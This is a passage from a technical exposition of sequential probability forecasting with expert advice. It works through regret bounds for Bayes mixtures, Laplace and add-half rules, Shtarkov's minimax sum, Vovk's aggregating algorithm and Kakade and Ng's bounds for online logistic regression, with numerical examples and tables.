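The proof makes no assumption about the outcomes, and the bound does not depend on the number of rounds. If the N experts start with equal weights, the regret is at most ln N, which is 6.91 nats for a thousand experts and 13.8 nats for a million. Over 10,000 rounds, a regret of 13.8 nats averages 0.0014 nats a round.

In each round, the learner gives the event probability P(past, event) / P(past). By Bayes' rule, this is an average of the experts' current forecasts, in which expert i has a weight proportional to πᵢ times the probability it gave to the past outcomes. An expert that gave probability 0 to an outcome that occurred has weight zero from then on.

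We can try the mixture on the World Series, with the betting odds as one expert, a constant 1/2 as the other, and equal prior weights. For the first game the experts give the Nationals probabilities of 0.349 and 0.5, so the mixture's forecast is 0.4245. The Nationals win, and the weights become 0.411 for the odds and 0.589 for the constant. The forecast for the second game is then 0.411 × 0.377 + 0.589 × 0.5 = 0.449. Over seven games the mixture assigns the sequence a probability of (0.00409 + 0.00781)/2 = 0.00595, a total loss of 5.124 nats. Its regret is 0.272, under the limit of ln 2 = 0.693.

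A betting argument gives the same bound without algebra. If a bettor divides the bank equally among N advisers and lets each bet their share as they like, the final bank is at least 1/N of what the best adviser would have made with the whole bank. Its logarithm is therefore at most ln N below the logarithm of that amount.

Over a whole game, the mixture never does better than its best expert, because the probability it gives the full sequence of outcomes is a weighted average of the experts' probabilities. If all the experts are poor, so is the mixture. A learner who distrusts the list can add experts with little extra loss, and the list can even be infinite. If the i-th expert has prior weight 1/(i(i + 1)), the weights add up to 1, and the extra loss relative to the thousandth expert is at most about 13.8 nats.

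No learner can guarantee regret below ln N for every set of N experts. With eight experts and three rounds, for example, each expert can be certain of a different one of the eight possible sequences. One expert will then be right every time and lose nothing, while an adversary can make the learner lose at least ln 2 per round. The regret is therefore at least 3 ln 2 = ln 8.

The proof is the same with side information, because each expert may use that information in any way. Wu, Heidari and colleagues (2022), in *Precise Regret Bounds for Log-loss via a Truncated Bayesian Algorithm*, write the mixture as a program that reads the side information before each forecast, and they credit the ln N bound to Vovk.

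### A coin of unknown bias

The constant forecasts, one for every number q between 0 and 1, are the simplest infinite class of experts. Suppose the event fails to happen in the first 99 of 100 rounds and happens in the last. The best constant forecast is 0.01, with a total loss of 99 × 0.01005 + 4.605 = 5.60 nats.

The obvious plug-in system forecasts the event's past frequency. It has no data in the first round, so suppose it forecasts 1/2. If the event first occurs in round 100, the system forecasts 0 in rounds 2 through 100. Its loss is zero in rounds 2 through 99 and infinite in round 100.

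Laplace's rule adds one imaginary event and one imaginary non-event to the record, so if the event has happened k times in m rounds, the forecast is (k + 1)/(m + 2). Suppose the event happens only in the last of 100 rounds. The rule assigns the first 99 outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 99/100. Their product is 1/100, which is a loss of 4.605 nats. In the last round the rule assigns the event a probability of 1/101, which adds 4.615 nats to the loss. The total is 9.22 nats, or 13.3 bits, for a sequence that takes 100 bits to write out in full.

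This rule is a Bayes mixture that gives equal weight to every constant forecast q, with an integral over q in place of the sum over experts. Under this mixture, each count of events from 0 to n has probability 1/(n + 1), divided equally among the sequences with that count. A particular sequence with k events therefore has probability 1/((n + 1)C(n, k)), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to place k events in n rounds. For our sequence this probability is 1/(101 × 100), so the total loss is ln 10,100, or 9.22. The total would be the same if the single event had come first, because the probability doesn't depend on the order of the outcomes.

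The worst case follows directly. The best constant is k/n, and the regret is

ln(n + 1) + ln[C(n, k)(k/n)ᵏ(1 − k/n)ⁿ⁻ᵏ].

The quantity in square brackets is the chance of getting exactly k heads in n tosses of a coin whose probability of heads is k/n. It can't exceed 1, so the regret is at most ln(n + 1), which it reaches when the event never happens or always happens. For 100 rounds the maximum is ln 101 = 4.62 nats.

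Laplace's rule does worst when k is close to 0 or n, so a better mixture should put more weight on constants near 0 and 1. In 1981 the information theorists Krichevsky and Trofimov proposed weighting them by 1/(π√(q(1 − q))), where π is now the number 3.14159…. The integral again gives a simple rule, which adds half an event and half a non-event to the record and forecasts (k + 1/2)/(m + 1). On our sequence its total loss is 8.17 nats. Its regret in 100 rounds is at most 2.88, again reached when the event never happens or always happens. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove that its regret over n rounds is at most ½ ln n + ln 2, where the leading term is half of Laplace's.

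*Sequential prediction under log-loss with side information* (2021) still uses the add-one rule for mathematical convenience, since its regret has the right order and only the constant is larger.

### Shtarkov's exact minimum

For log loss, a sum determines how much better any rule could do. *Confidence Sequences for Generalized Linear Models via Regret Analysis* (2025) traces the argument to a 1987 paper by Shtarkov. For most losses, nobody can write down the best possible forecaster.

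For each sequence y, let M(y) be the largest probability that any expert gives to it. The learner's regret on y is ln(M(y)/P(y)), where P(y) is the learner's own probability. The learner would like P(y) to equal M(y) everywhere, but the M(y) add up to some number S greater than 1 (unless the experts all agree), and the P(y) must add up to 1. Dividing by S gives the learner

P*(y) = M(y)/S,

and the regret is then exactly ln S on every sequence. Any other forecaster gives some sequence a smaller probability than P* does, because both sets of probabilities add up to 1, and on that sequence its regret is more than ln S. So ln S is the smallest worst-case regret possible, and only P* attains it. Since the largest of N numbers is at most their sum, S is at most N for a finite class, which gives the ln N bound a second time.

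For example, over two rounds, the best constant forecast for each sequence gives 00 and 11 a probability of 1 each, and 01 and 10 a probability of 1/4 each. These sum to S = 2.5, so the minimum worst-case regret is ln 2.5 = 0.916. Dividing by S, the learner gives 00 and 11 a probability of 0.4 each, and 01 and 10 a probability of 0.1 each. It therefore forecasts 1/2 in the first round and, after a 0, 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 in the second. The add-half rule would give 0.25 after a 0, and Laplace's rule would give 1/3.

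If the game lasts three rounds instead, S is 2 + 6 × 4/27 = 2.889, and the forecast after a 0 becomes 0.205. The best forecast for tomorrow thus depends on how long the game will last, which is awkward for a weather office. Calculating the exact forecast directly also means adding up 2ⁿ terms, and it requires every expert's forecast after every possible history. A Bayes mixture uses only the forecasts the experts actually make, and it can be computed without knowing n.

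For 100 rounds with constant forecasts, the sum is 13.21, so the minimum regret is 2.58 nats. The table compares the three methods on particular sequences.

| Events in 100 rounds | Loss of best constant | Regret, add-one | Regret, add-half | Regret, Shtarkov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.62 | 2.88 | 2.58 |
| 1 | 5.60 | 3.62 | 2.57 | 2.58 |
| 50 | 69.31 | 2.08 | 2.53 | 2.58 |

Laplace's rule is the best of the three when the event happens about half the time, and it beats the add-half rule whenever the count lies between 12 and 88. A forecaster would lose nothing by using it for ball games between evenly matched teams, but should prefer the add-half rule for floods. For a fair coin, Laplace's rule has a smaller error than Krichevsky's. *Applications of Universal Source Coding to Statistical Analysis of Time Series* (2008) puts the error of Krichevsky's rule at half that of Laplace's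 for outcomes drawn independently from a fixed distribution, but this factor of two compares upper bounds over all coins.

For long games the size of S follows from Stirling's formula for factorials. The sequences with k events together contribute about √(n/(2πk(n − k))) to S. Summed over k, the terms 1/√(k(n − k)) approach π, so S is close to √(πn/2), and the minimum regret is close to

½ ln n + ½ ln(π/2).

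For n = 100 this gives 2.53, slightly below the exact value. The ½ ln n term arises because n rounds of data are too few to distinguish values of q much closer together than about 1/√n. A grid of roughly √n constants therefore does nearly as well as the whole range, and mixing √n experts adds at most ln √n = ½ ln n to the loss of the best one. Haussler, Kivinen and Warmuth (1998), in *Sequential Prediction of Individual Sequences Under General Loss Functions*, credit this argument to Rissanen, who showed that the extra loss for a smooth class with d parameters is about (d/2) ln n.

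The add-half rule's worst-case regret exceeds the minimum by an amount that approaches ½ ln 2, or about 0.35 nats. The gap is 0.30 nats at 100 rounds, which is 11 per cent of the regret, and it is still 5 per cent at a million rounds. *Alpha-NML Universal Predictors* (2022) therefore describes the rule's near-optimality as purely asymptotic, with a substantial difference at finite lengths. But 0.35 nats over a whole game will seldom matter to a forecaster.

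Nor does the ½ ln n come from a few freak sequences. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that whatever the learner does, for nearly every possible count of events the regret can't be much smaller than ½ ln n on more than a small share of the sequences with that count. (The words "nearly every count" matter. Among all 2ⁿ sequences, the great majority have about as many events as non-events, and a learner who always says 1/2 does well on those.)

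Regret generally grows with the size of the class of experts. For example, the experts' forecasts may depend on the last j outcomes, as when rain today makes rain tomorrow more likely. A learner can keep a separate add-half estimate for each of the 2ʲ possible recent histories, and its regret is then at most 2ʲ(½ ln(n/2ʲ) + ln 2). With 100 rounds, this bound is 5.3 nats for j = 1 and 40 nats for j = 5. The second figure is more than half of the 69.3 nats lost by a forecaster who says 1/2 every time, so a learner should hesitate to compete with such a large class in a short game.

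Shtarkov's sum extends to side information that may depend on earlier outcomes. In *Sequential Probability Assignment with Contexts* (2024), Liu, Attias and Roy prove that the minimum regret is then the logarithm of the largest such sum over all the ways the side information could depend on those outcomes.

### Leaving one out

Whether to add one or a half depends on the test. In *Leave-One-Out Learning with Log-Loss*, Fogel and Feder (2025) remove each of N outcomes in turn, let the learner forecast it from the other N − 1, and average the log losses. The learner's regret is this average minus the average log loss of the best constant forecast for all N outcomes. As before, an adversary may choose the outcomes.

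For yes/no events they prove that the smallest worst-case regret is 1/N, up to smaller terms, and that the add-one rule attains it. The add-half rule does not. Take 99 non-events and one event again:

| Method on 99 non-events and one event | Sequential total (nats) | Leave-one-out total (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Best constant, 0.01 | 5.60 | 5.60 |
| Add-one | 9.22 | 6.60 |
| Add-half | 8.17 | 6.79 |

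The ranking changes because only the sequential game has early rounds, when the rules have little data. The add-half rule moves towards 0 faster than Laplace's rule, so it gains 1.73 nats on the 99 non-events, mostly in those rounds. It loses 0.68 nats when the event happens. In the leave-one-out test every forecast rests on 99 outcomes, so the add-half rule gains only 0.48 nats on the non-events, less than the 0.68 it loses on the event.

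Fogel and Feder also found that if the outcomes are independent draws from a fixed distribution and the learner forecasts one new draw, the smallest worst-case regret is only 1/(2N), even though the data are then a less accurate guide. The difference comes from a bias that arises when each outcome is forecast from the others. Suppose 50 of 100 outcomes are events. If we remove an event, the frequency of events among the rest is 49/99, and if we remove a non-event, the frequency of non-events is 49/99. The remaining data always understate the frequency of the removed outcome. A learner who uses the plain frequency loses about 0.0102 nats per outcome to this bias, close to 1/N. Random errors in independent draws are larger, but they fall on both sides and their first-order effects cancel.

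For a new random draw, no plain add-constant rule reaches the minimum of 1/(2N). The best gets 0.509/N, while an add-three-quarters rule reaches the minimum if it is adjusted for cases where one outcome is very rare. The right constant therefore depends on how the forecasts are scored. When losses add up from the first round, it is still one half, at least against the worst sequence. A leave-one-out total is not always minus the logarithm of a probability for the sequence, so the bounds for mixtures don't carry over to it. The underlying difference, which Dawid gives in his abstract for a conference tutorial, *Prequential Analysis*, is that two observations can each contribute to the other's forecast in cross-validation but not in sequential forecasting.

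### Vovk's aggregating algorithm

The mixture bound for log loss has a three-line proof because probabilities multiply. In 1990 Vovk found an algorithm that gives the same kind of bound for many other losses. Haussler, Kivinen and Warmuth later simplified the proof.

The algorithm has a learning rate η, a positive number. It gives expert i a weight proportional to πᵢe^(−ηLᵢ), where Lᵢ is that expert's total loss so far. Before each forecast it works out, for each of the two outcomes y, an allowance

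a(y) = −(1/η) ln[w₁e^(−ηℓ(p₁, y)) + … + w_N e^(−ηℓ(p_N, y))],

where the w's are the current weights, scaled to add up to 1, and the p's are the experts' forecasts. The allowance is a kind of average of the experts' losses that leans towards the smaller ones. The algorithm then looks for a forecast p whose loss is within the allowance for both outcomes: ℓ(p, 0) ≤ a(0) and ℓ(p, 1) ≤ a(1). If such a forecast exists for every set of experts and weights, the loss is η-mixable.

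The bound follows by adding up. Let W be the sum of πᵢe^(−ηLᵢ) over the experts. It starts at 1, and the quantity in square brackets is the factor by which W changes in the round. Over the whole game the allowances therefore add up to −(1/η) ln W. Since W is at least πᵢe^(−ηLᵢ) for any expert i,

learner's total loss ≤ Lᵢ + (1/η) ln(1/πᵢ).

With equal weights the regret is at most (ln N)/η.

With log loss and η = 1, e^(−ℓ(pᵢ, 1)) equals pᵢ, so the square brackets contain the weighted average of the experts' forecasts if the event happens and 1 minus that average if it doesn't. Forecasting the average therefore turns the inequality in each round into an equality, whichever outcome occurs, and the aggregating algorithm is then the Bayes mixture.

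With the Brier score, a forecast can lose less than its allowance. Suppose one expert says 0 and the other says 1, with equal weights, and let η = 2. The allowance is −½ ln((1 + e^(−2))/2) = 0.283 for either outcome, and a forecast of 1/2 loses only 0.25. This slack disappears as both experts approach one half. If they say ½ + ε and ½ − ε, the allowance is about ¼ + ε² − ηε²/2, while a forecast of 1/2 still loses ¼ and any other forecast loses more under one of the outcomes. So η can't exceed 2, and η = 2 works for all experts. One forecast that works is ½ + (a(0) − a(1))/2, which leaves the same slack for both outcomes. It isn't always the plain average of the experts.

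### The constant as a ratio of curvatures

The constants come from the loss's prediction curve, which plots each forecast p from 0 to 1 as a point whose horizontal position is the loss if the event doesn't happen and whose vertical position is the loss if it does. For log loss the curve satisfies e^(−x) + e^(−y) = 1. For the Brier score it consists of the points (p², (1 − p)²).

Vovk (2015) shows that the largest η for which a smooth proper loss is η-mixable is the smallest ratio, over all p, of the curvature of its prediction curve to that of log loss at the same p. For the Brier score the ratio is 1/(2p(1 − p)), which is smallest at p = 1/2, where it equals 2. Multiplying a loss by η enlarges its curve η times and divides the curvature by η, so the Brier curve can double in size before it becomes flatter than the log-loss curve anywhere. *The Geometry of Mixability* (Cabrera Pacheco and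 Williamson, 2023) proves a geometric version of this condition. A loss is η-mixable exactly when the region on and above its enlarged curve, slid without turning until it touches the edge of the log-loss region, stays inside that region whichever point of the edge it touches.

For proper losses, the ratio also equals 1/(p(1 − p)w(p)), where w(p) is the weight the loss puts on the decision threshold p. The constants therefore follow directly from the weights in the earlier table of proper losses.

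| Loss | p(1 − p)w(p) | Upper limit | Largest η | Regret bound, 1,000 experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6.91 |
| Brier score | 2p(1 − p) | 0.5 | 2 | 3.45 |
| Spherical score | p(1 − p)/r(p)³ | 0.707 | 1.41 | 4.88 |
| MacKay's earthquake score | 1 − p | 1 | 1 | 6.91 |
| Boosting loss | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | none | none | none |

Among these losses, only log loss has the same entry at every p. The boosting loss isn't mixable because its penalty rises too fast near 0 and 1.

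Log loss and the Brier score have different units, so the smaller bound for the Brier score doesn't mean that competing under it is easier. Dividing each bound by the loss from one forecast of 1/2 gives, for a thousand experts, 10 under log loss and almost 14 under the Brier score.

Nobody can improve these constants in general. *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* (Chernov and Vovk, 2018) restates the theorem that no strategy can guarantee a regret of (ln N)/η if the loss is not η-mixable. Haussler and colleagues prove the lower bound using random outcomes and randomly generated experts, so the average case in their construction is nearly as hard as the worst case.

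Chernov and Vovk also show that a single sequence of forecasts can keep the regret against N experts below ln(2N) under log loss and below ½ ln(2N) under the Brier score. With a thousand experts, covering both scores raises the limit from 6.91 to 7.60 for log loss and from 3.45 to 3.80 for the Brier score. This is a small increase to accept when people disagree about which score to use.

### Why absolute loss is harder

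The absolute error |p − y| has the prediction curve (p, 1 − p), a straight line, so the ratio is zero and no η works. For example, if two equally weighted experts forecast 0 and 1, the allowance is −(1/η) ln((1 + e^(−η))/2). This is 0.380 at η = 1 and 0.4875 at η = 0.1, and it is below one half for every positive η. But any forecast p loses p under one outcome and 1 − p under the other, and one of these is at least one half, so every forecast exceeds the allowance under at least one outcome.

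Fair coin tosses give a lower bound on the regret. Whatever the learner forecasts, its expected absolute loss is 1/2 a round, or n/2 in all. The better of the two experts loses the smaller of the number of heads and the number of tails, which on average is about √(n/(2π)) below n/2. The learner's expected regret is therefore about 4 after 100 tosses and 40 after 10,000, and on some sequence its regret must be at least that large. Under the Brier score, the learner could forecast 1/2 and lose 0.25 a round while each expert lost 0.5 on average. The Brier score is curved, so a forecast between those of two disagreeing experts loses less than the average of their losses, whereas under the absolute loss a forecast midway between them loses exactly that average.

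Haussler and colleagues prove that with N experts, the worst-case regret over n forecasts grows at least in proportion to √(n ln N) for absolute loss and for other losses whose prediction curves have a flat stretch. By contrast, a learner's regret under the Brier score against two experts, one who always forecasts 0 and one who always forecasts 1, never exceeds ½ ln 2 (about 0.35), however many outcomes the learner forecasts.

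## Smoothing a model's weights: the curvature bound of 2004

A Bayes mixture loses at most ln(1/π) nats more than an expert with prior weight π. In online logistic regression every weight vector θ is an expert, and no prior can give all of them positive prior weight. Under a Gaussian prior, for example, each vector has prior weight zero, so ln(1/π) is infinite and the bound is useless. The constant forecasts of the last section are also an infinite class, but their mixture's loss has an exact formula, while the integral over θ in logistic regression does not.

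Kakade and Ng avoided this problem in 2004 by comparing the mixture with a distribution over weight vectors centred on the best one. Vectors close to the best one make nearly the same forecasts, and together they have positive prior probability. How wide the distribution can be depends on the curvature of the loss in the logit.

Suppose there are d weights and n rounds. (Kakade and Ng write n for the number of weights and T for the number of rounds.) The prior gives each weight an independent Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance ν². Every input vector x has length at most 1. An adversary may choose both the inputs and the outcomes.

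### From one expert to a cloud

The first step is easiest to see with a finite list of experts with prior weights π₁, …, π_N. Let q₁, …, q_N be any other weights that add up to 1. The mixture's probability for the whole sequence of outcomes is

P(y) = q₁ · (π₁P₁(y)/q₁) + … + q_N · (π_N P_N(y)/q_N).

This is an average with weights q, and the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

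mixture's loss ≤ (q₁L₁ + … + q_N L_N) + q₁ ln(q₁/π₁) + … + q_N ln(q_N/π_N),

where Lᵢ is expert i's total loss. The logarithmic terms add up to the KL divergence of the prior from q, now between two weightings of the experts instead of two forecasts. If q puts all its weight on expert i, the divergence is ln(1/πᵢ), which is the old bound. Spreading q can do better. If ten experts out of a thousand have the same lowest loss, putting a tenth of the weight on each costs ln 100 = 4.61 nats, compared with ln 1000 = 6.91 for a single expert.

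With infinitely many experts, the sums become integrals and the inequality still holds. Kakade and Ng prove it with Bayes' rule, which also shows that the slack is exactly the KL divergence of the learner's final weighting of the experts from the cloud. The cloud appears only in the proof, so we can choose it after seeing all the outcomes.

Kakade and Ng credit Freund, Schapire, Singer and Warmuth (1997) with a very similar result for finite classes. In the comments on *NIPS: Online Bayes*, a blog post about Kakade and Ng's paper, one reader thought the 1997 work had already proved the theorem. Another replied that, as far as they remembered, it covered only yes/no outcomes, which are the only ones that matter here.

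For the cloud, Kakade and Ng take a Gaussian with its centre at the chosen expert θ* and standard deviation ε in every direction. The KL divergence is then

d ln(ν/ε) + (‖θ*‖² + dε²)/(2ν²) − d/2,

where ‖θ*‖ is the length of the vector θ*. A narrow cloud is expensive, because d ln(ν/ε) grows without limit as ε shrinks.

### What moving the weights costs

A wide cloud has a cost too, since most of its members forecast worse than the centre. In a given round, let z* = θ*·x be the centre's logit and f the loss as a function of the logit. A vector drawn at random from the cloud has a logit z with mean z* and variance ε²‖x‖², which is at most ε². Taylor's theorem gives

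f(z) = f(z*) + f′(z*)(z − z*) + ½f″(ξ)(z − z*)²,

where ξ is some point between z* and z. When we average over the cloud, the middle term disappears, because z is as far above z* as below it on average. If the curvature f″ is never more than c, then

average loss of the cloud ≤ loss of the centre + (c/2) × variance of the logit.

For log loss, c is 1/4, so the gap is at most one eighth of the variance. Kakade and Ng used c = 1. Kakade, Seeger and Foster use the sharp value in a follow-up, *Worst-Case Bounds for Gaussian Process Models*, and Shamir (2020) writes out the proof with the division by 8 in *Logistic Regression Regret*.

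The limit is nearly reached when the forecast at the centre is one half. If half the cloud has logit 1 and the other half −1, the variance is 1 and the average loss is 0.813 nats. The loss at the centre is 0.693 nats, so the difference is 0.120, just under the limit of 0.125.

The argument does not depend on the slope f′. When the centre is confident and wrong, the loss changes steeply with the logit, but its graph is nearly straight there, so the higher losses of vectors that do worse than the centre and the lower losses of those that do better almost cancel. The argument therefore works even though log loss has no upper limit, because it needs only a limit on the curvature.

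### Choosing the width

Over n rounds, the cloud's average loss exceeds the centre's by at most ncε²/2. Adding the KL divergence bounds the regret for every ε. One example has d = 10 weights, n = 10,000 rounds, ν = 1, ‖θ*‖ = 3 and c = 1/4.

| Width of the cloud, ε | Extra loss of the cloud | KL divergence | Total (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 45.6 | 45.7 |
| 0.063 | 5.0 | 27.1 | 32.1 |
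| 0.1 | 12.5 | 22.6 | 35.1 |
| 0.3 | 112.5 | 12.0 | 124.5 |

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best width, ε² = dν²/(d + ncν²). For long games this is close to d/(nc), so the cloud narrows in proportion to 1/√n, as did the spacing of the grid of constant forecasts. Substituting it makes the terms without a logarithm cancel, apart from the one containing ‖θ*‖, and leaves Kakade and Ng's theorem:

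mixture's total loss ≤ θ*'s total loss + ‖θ*‖²/(2ν²) + (d/2) ln(1 + ncν²/d).

In the example the bound is 4.5 + 5 ln 251 = 32.1 nats, or 0.003 per round. With c = 1, the value Kakade and Ng use, it would be 39.0 nats. If the inputs can have length up to R instead of 1, c must be multiplied by R².

To test the theorem, suppose there is one weight, the input is always 1, and the event never happens in 100 rounds. The experts are then the constant forecasts, and the best of them is 0. Its logit is minus infinity, so the term ‖θ*‖²/(2ν²) is infinite. But the theorem holds for every θ*, so we can compare the mixture with a less extreme expert. An expert with logit −3.35 forecasts 0.034 and loses 3.4 nats. With ν = 1 the other two terms add 5.6 and 1.6, so the mixture loses at most 10.7 nats. The add-half rule loses 2.9 nats on the same sequence. The bound is loose when the best forecasts are extreme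 and the prior favours moderate ones.

### Two ways of averaging

The mixture's loss is the loss of the single forecast made by averaging the experts' probabilities. The cloud's loss in the proof is the average of the experts' separate losses, which is the expected loss from drawing a weight vector at random and forecasting with it. Kakade and Ng point out that the logarithm and the averaging come in opposite orders in these two losses.

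The average loss of random weights is never below the loss of the centre, because log loss is convex in the logit. The loss of the averaged probability is never above the average loss, because −ln p is convex in p. Whether the averaged probability has a lower loss than the centre depends on the outcome. In the next table, the event happens each time, and half of the random weights give a logit 1 higher than the centre's while the other half give a logit 1 lower.

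| Centre's logit | Centre's forecast | Centre's loss | Average loss of the cloud | Loss of the averaged probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.028 | 0.027 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.181 | 0.172 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.813 | 0.693 |
| −4 | 0.018 | 4.018 | 4.028 | 3.610 |

Averaging the probabilities of a symmetric cloud pulls the forecast towards one half. This raises the loss by 0.009 nats when the centre is confident and right, at logit 4, and lowers it by 0.408 nats when the centre is confident and wrong, at logit −4. At logit 0 the average is still one half, so the loss does not change.

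Averaging the probabilities is not a free gain, however, since log loss is strictly proper. If events that the centre forecasts at 98.2 per cent really do happen 98.2 per cent of the time, replacing its forecast by the average loses 0.002 nats a round. The average does better only if they happen less than about 97.8 per cent of the time, in other words if the centre is overconfident. A learner with little data often is. (People also pull forecasts towards one half directly, without random weights; the next section deals with that.)

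The distinction also matters for predicting how a fitted model will do on new data. Huggins and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Risk and Regret of Hierarchical Bayesian Learners*, turn a regret bound into a guarantee for a forecaster who draws weights at random from the final weighting. When the cloud is the final weighting, the inequality from the first step becomes an equality, so the KL divergence of the final weighting from the prior is the mixture's loss minus the average loss of the random weights. On average, the random weights lose at least as much as the best single vector, so the divergence can't exceed the regret. Known theorems then limit the difference between performance on old and new data.

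With a regret of 32 nats over 10,000 rounds, the average loss on new data is within about 0.06 of the average loss on the old data, with 95 per cent probability. This bound requires independent draws from a fixed distribution and a loss between 0 and 1, such as the share of wrong yes/no calls, so it doesn't cover log loss, which has no upper limit.

### The single most probable weight vector

The mixture's forecast requires integrating over all d weights, which takes a lot of computation. In practice people usually fit one vector, the most probable one given the data so far. This vector minimises the total past loss plus ‖θ‖²/(2ν²), and finding it is an ordinary convex problem. Statisticians call the method regularised logistic regression.

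For this method Kakade and Ng prove a much weaker result. If ν is at most 0.5, then for every θ*

total loss ≤ 4 × θ*'s total loss + 2‖θ*‖²/ν² + 2d ln(1 + nν²/d).

The factor of 4 weakens the limit for the most probable vector. In the same example with ν = 0.5, if the best expert loses 0.3 nats a round, or 3,000 in all, the limit is about 12,180 nats, but a forecast of one half in every round loses only 6,931. The limit is below that loss only if the best expert loses less than about 0.17 nats a round. For the mixture with the same prior, the limit is 3,039 nats.

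Kakade and Ng get the factor by comparing the two methods round by round. The Gaussian prior keeps the learner's weighting at least as narrow as the prior, so the averaged probability can't be much higher than that of the most probable vector. If the most probable vector gave the actual outcome a probability below one half, averaging raises that probability by a factor of at most 1.6, which reduces the loss by at most 0.47. The loss was at least ln 2 = 0.69, so at least 32 per cent of it remains, and the most probable vector loses at most about three times as much as the mixture. If the probability was above one half, the most probable vector loses at most twice as much. Kakade and Ng round up to 4.

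The factor is an upper limit, and they give no sequence on which regularised logistic regression loses three or four times as much as the best expert. They do construct a sequence for linear regression under squared error, on which the most probable vector loses more than the best expert by an amount proportional to the number of rounds. The last row of the table above suggests that the most probable vector is weak when it makes a confident mistake, because it takes the full loss, while the mixture includes other vectors that reduce the loss.

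### When the best weights are large

The term ‖θ*‖²/(2ν²) arises because the prior is centred on zero. It grows quickly if the best weights lie far outside the range where the prior puts most of its probability. Shamir finds that the limit on the regret is smallest when ν² is about ‖θ*‖²/d, which makes the term d/2. In the example, ν² is then 0.9 and the limit stays at 32.1.

Foster and colleagues note that with this choice the 2004 analysis gives the same rate as their 2018 theorem, which uses a uniform prior over all vectors of length up to B. The 2018 theorem has a larger constant, with 5d in front of the logarithm where Kakade and Ng have d/2, and its bound for B = 3 in the example is about 400 nats.

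Nobody knows ‖θ*‖ in advance, and guessing too high and guessing too low are not equally bad. Huggins and Tenenbaum recommend putting a prior on ν. The resulting prior on the weights is a Student's t distribution, which has much heavier tails than a Gaussian. The table applies their theorem to the example, with c = 1/4 and a t distribution of scale 1 and ten degrees of freedom.

| Prior on the weights | Limit on regret if ‖θ*‖ = 3 | If ‖θ*‖ = 30 |
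|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, ν = 1 | 32.1 | 477.6 |
| Gaussian, ν = 10 | 50.7 | 55.1 |
| Student's t | 34.5 | 73.2 |

With the t distribution, the penalty for distant weights grows with the logarithm of their length instead of its square. Compared with a Gaussian, the t distribution adds 2.4 nats to the penalty if the weights turn out to be small and removes about 400 if they are large. A Gaussian that is too wide by a factor of ten adds under 20 nats, so a forecaster who must use a Gaussian should err on the wide side.

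If a plane separates all the inputs for which the event happened from all those for which it didn't, lengthening a θ that defines this plane always lowers the loss, which approaches zero, so no finite ‖θ*‖ is best. Kakade and Ng's bound grows by about d ln 10 for each tenfold increase in ν. Di Gennaro and colleagues proved in 2026 that the mixture's actual loss does not grow this way. Once ν is large enough, the mixture's total loss is at most (d − 1) ln(2/m) plus a constant times ln d, regardless of the number of rounds or any further increase in ν. Here m is the margin, the smallest distance of any input from the separating plane divided by the length of the longest input. For ten weights and a margin of 0.1, the main term is 27 nats.

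Under a very wide prior, nearly every vector forecasts close to 0 or 1, and those that have been wrong even once have almost no weight left in the mixture. The mixture's forecast becomes the share of the remaining directions that forecast close to 1.

### The cost of many weights

The other term, (d/2) ln(1 + ncν²/d), never exceeds ncν²/2, however many inputs the model has, because ln(1 + x) is at most x. With n = 10,000 and ‖θ*‖ = 3, a narrow prior with ν² = 0.06 keeps the whole limit at 150 nats, or 0.015 a round, even for a million weights. However, this limit grows with √n instead of ln n.

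Kakade, Seeger and Foster take the idea to its end and drop the weights altogether. They put a prior directly on the function that turns inputs into logits, a Gaussian process. It is specified by a kernel K(x, x′), which gives the covariance of the logits at any two inputs. The regret against a function g is then at most

½‖g‖² + ½ ln det(I + cK),

where K is now the n × n table of the kernel's values at the inputs that occurred, I is the identity matrix, det is the determinant, and ‖g‖ measures how rough g is by the kernel's standards. For a linear kernel this gives back the theorem of 2004.

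The determinant depends on how much the inputs resemble each other. Suppose K(x, x) = 1 and c = 1/4. If the same input comes up 10,000 times, the second term is ½ ln 2501 = 3.9 nats. If the 10,000 inputs are all unrelated, it is 1,116 nats and keeps growing by 0.11 nats a round. An adversary who can keep choosing unrelated inputs can therefore make the bound useless.

If only a few inputs are relevant, a prior that allows weights of exactly zero does better. Huggins and Tenenbaum analyse the "spike and slab" prior, under which each weight is zero with probability p and otherwise Gaussian. Suppose the best expert has ten nonzero weights out of 5,000, with n = 10,000, ‖θ*‖ = 3 and ν = 1 as before. If p is set so that all 5,000 weights are zero with probability one half, the regret is at most about 125 nats. The common choice p = 1/2 gives a bound of about 3,500, because an average of 2,500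 weights are then nonzero under the prior. A Gaussian prior gives 1,018 with ν = 1 and 149 with the best possible ν. The advantage of the spike and slab is larger in longer games. After a million rounds its bound is 148, against about 1,390 for the best Gaussian.

Huggins and Tenenbaum also consider several related tasks whose weights share a prior. Their example is an image classifier for 200 kinds of object, some with very few labelled pictures. Sharing a prior had improved it on most kinds but made it worse on "merchandise" and on "umbrella", which looks like few other objects. Their limit contains the squared distances between the tasks' best weight vectors, so sharing helps a task whose best weights are close to those of the others, and can hurt one whose best weights are not.

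### Whether the one half can be improved

For large n the bound grows like (d/2) ln n. Shamir proves that no learner can improve on this rate when d is fixed. The proof divides the game into d equal blocks and makes only one input nonzero in each, a different one each time. Predicting a block is then like predicting n/d tosses of a coin with unknown bias, which are enough to distinguish about √(n/d) values of the bias. Across all d blocks this gives about (n/d)^(d/2) distinguishable combinations, and the worst-case regret is at least roughly the logarithm of that number.

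Wu and colleagues find that for experts whose forecasts change smoothly with d parameters, the regret can be as large as d ln(n/d), to leading order. If the logarithm of the forecast also has bounded second derivatives, the regret is half that. Without this bound, an expert may forecast close to 0 in such a way that changing a parameter by ε changes the loss in proportion to ε, so the cloud must have a width of about 1/n. When the first-order changes cancel and the curvature is bounded, the loss increases in proportion to ε². A width of about 1/√n is then enough, and the logarithm of the width is half as large.

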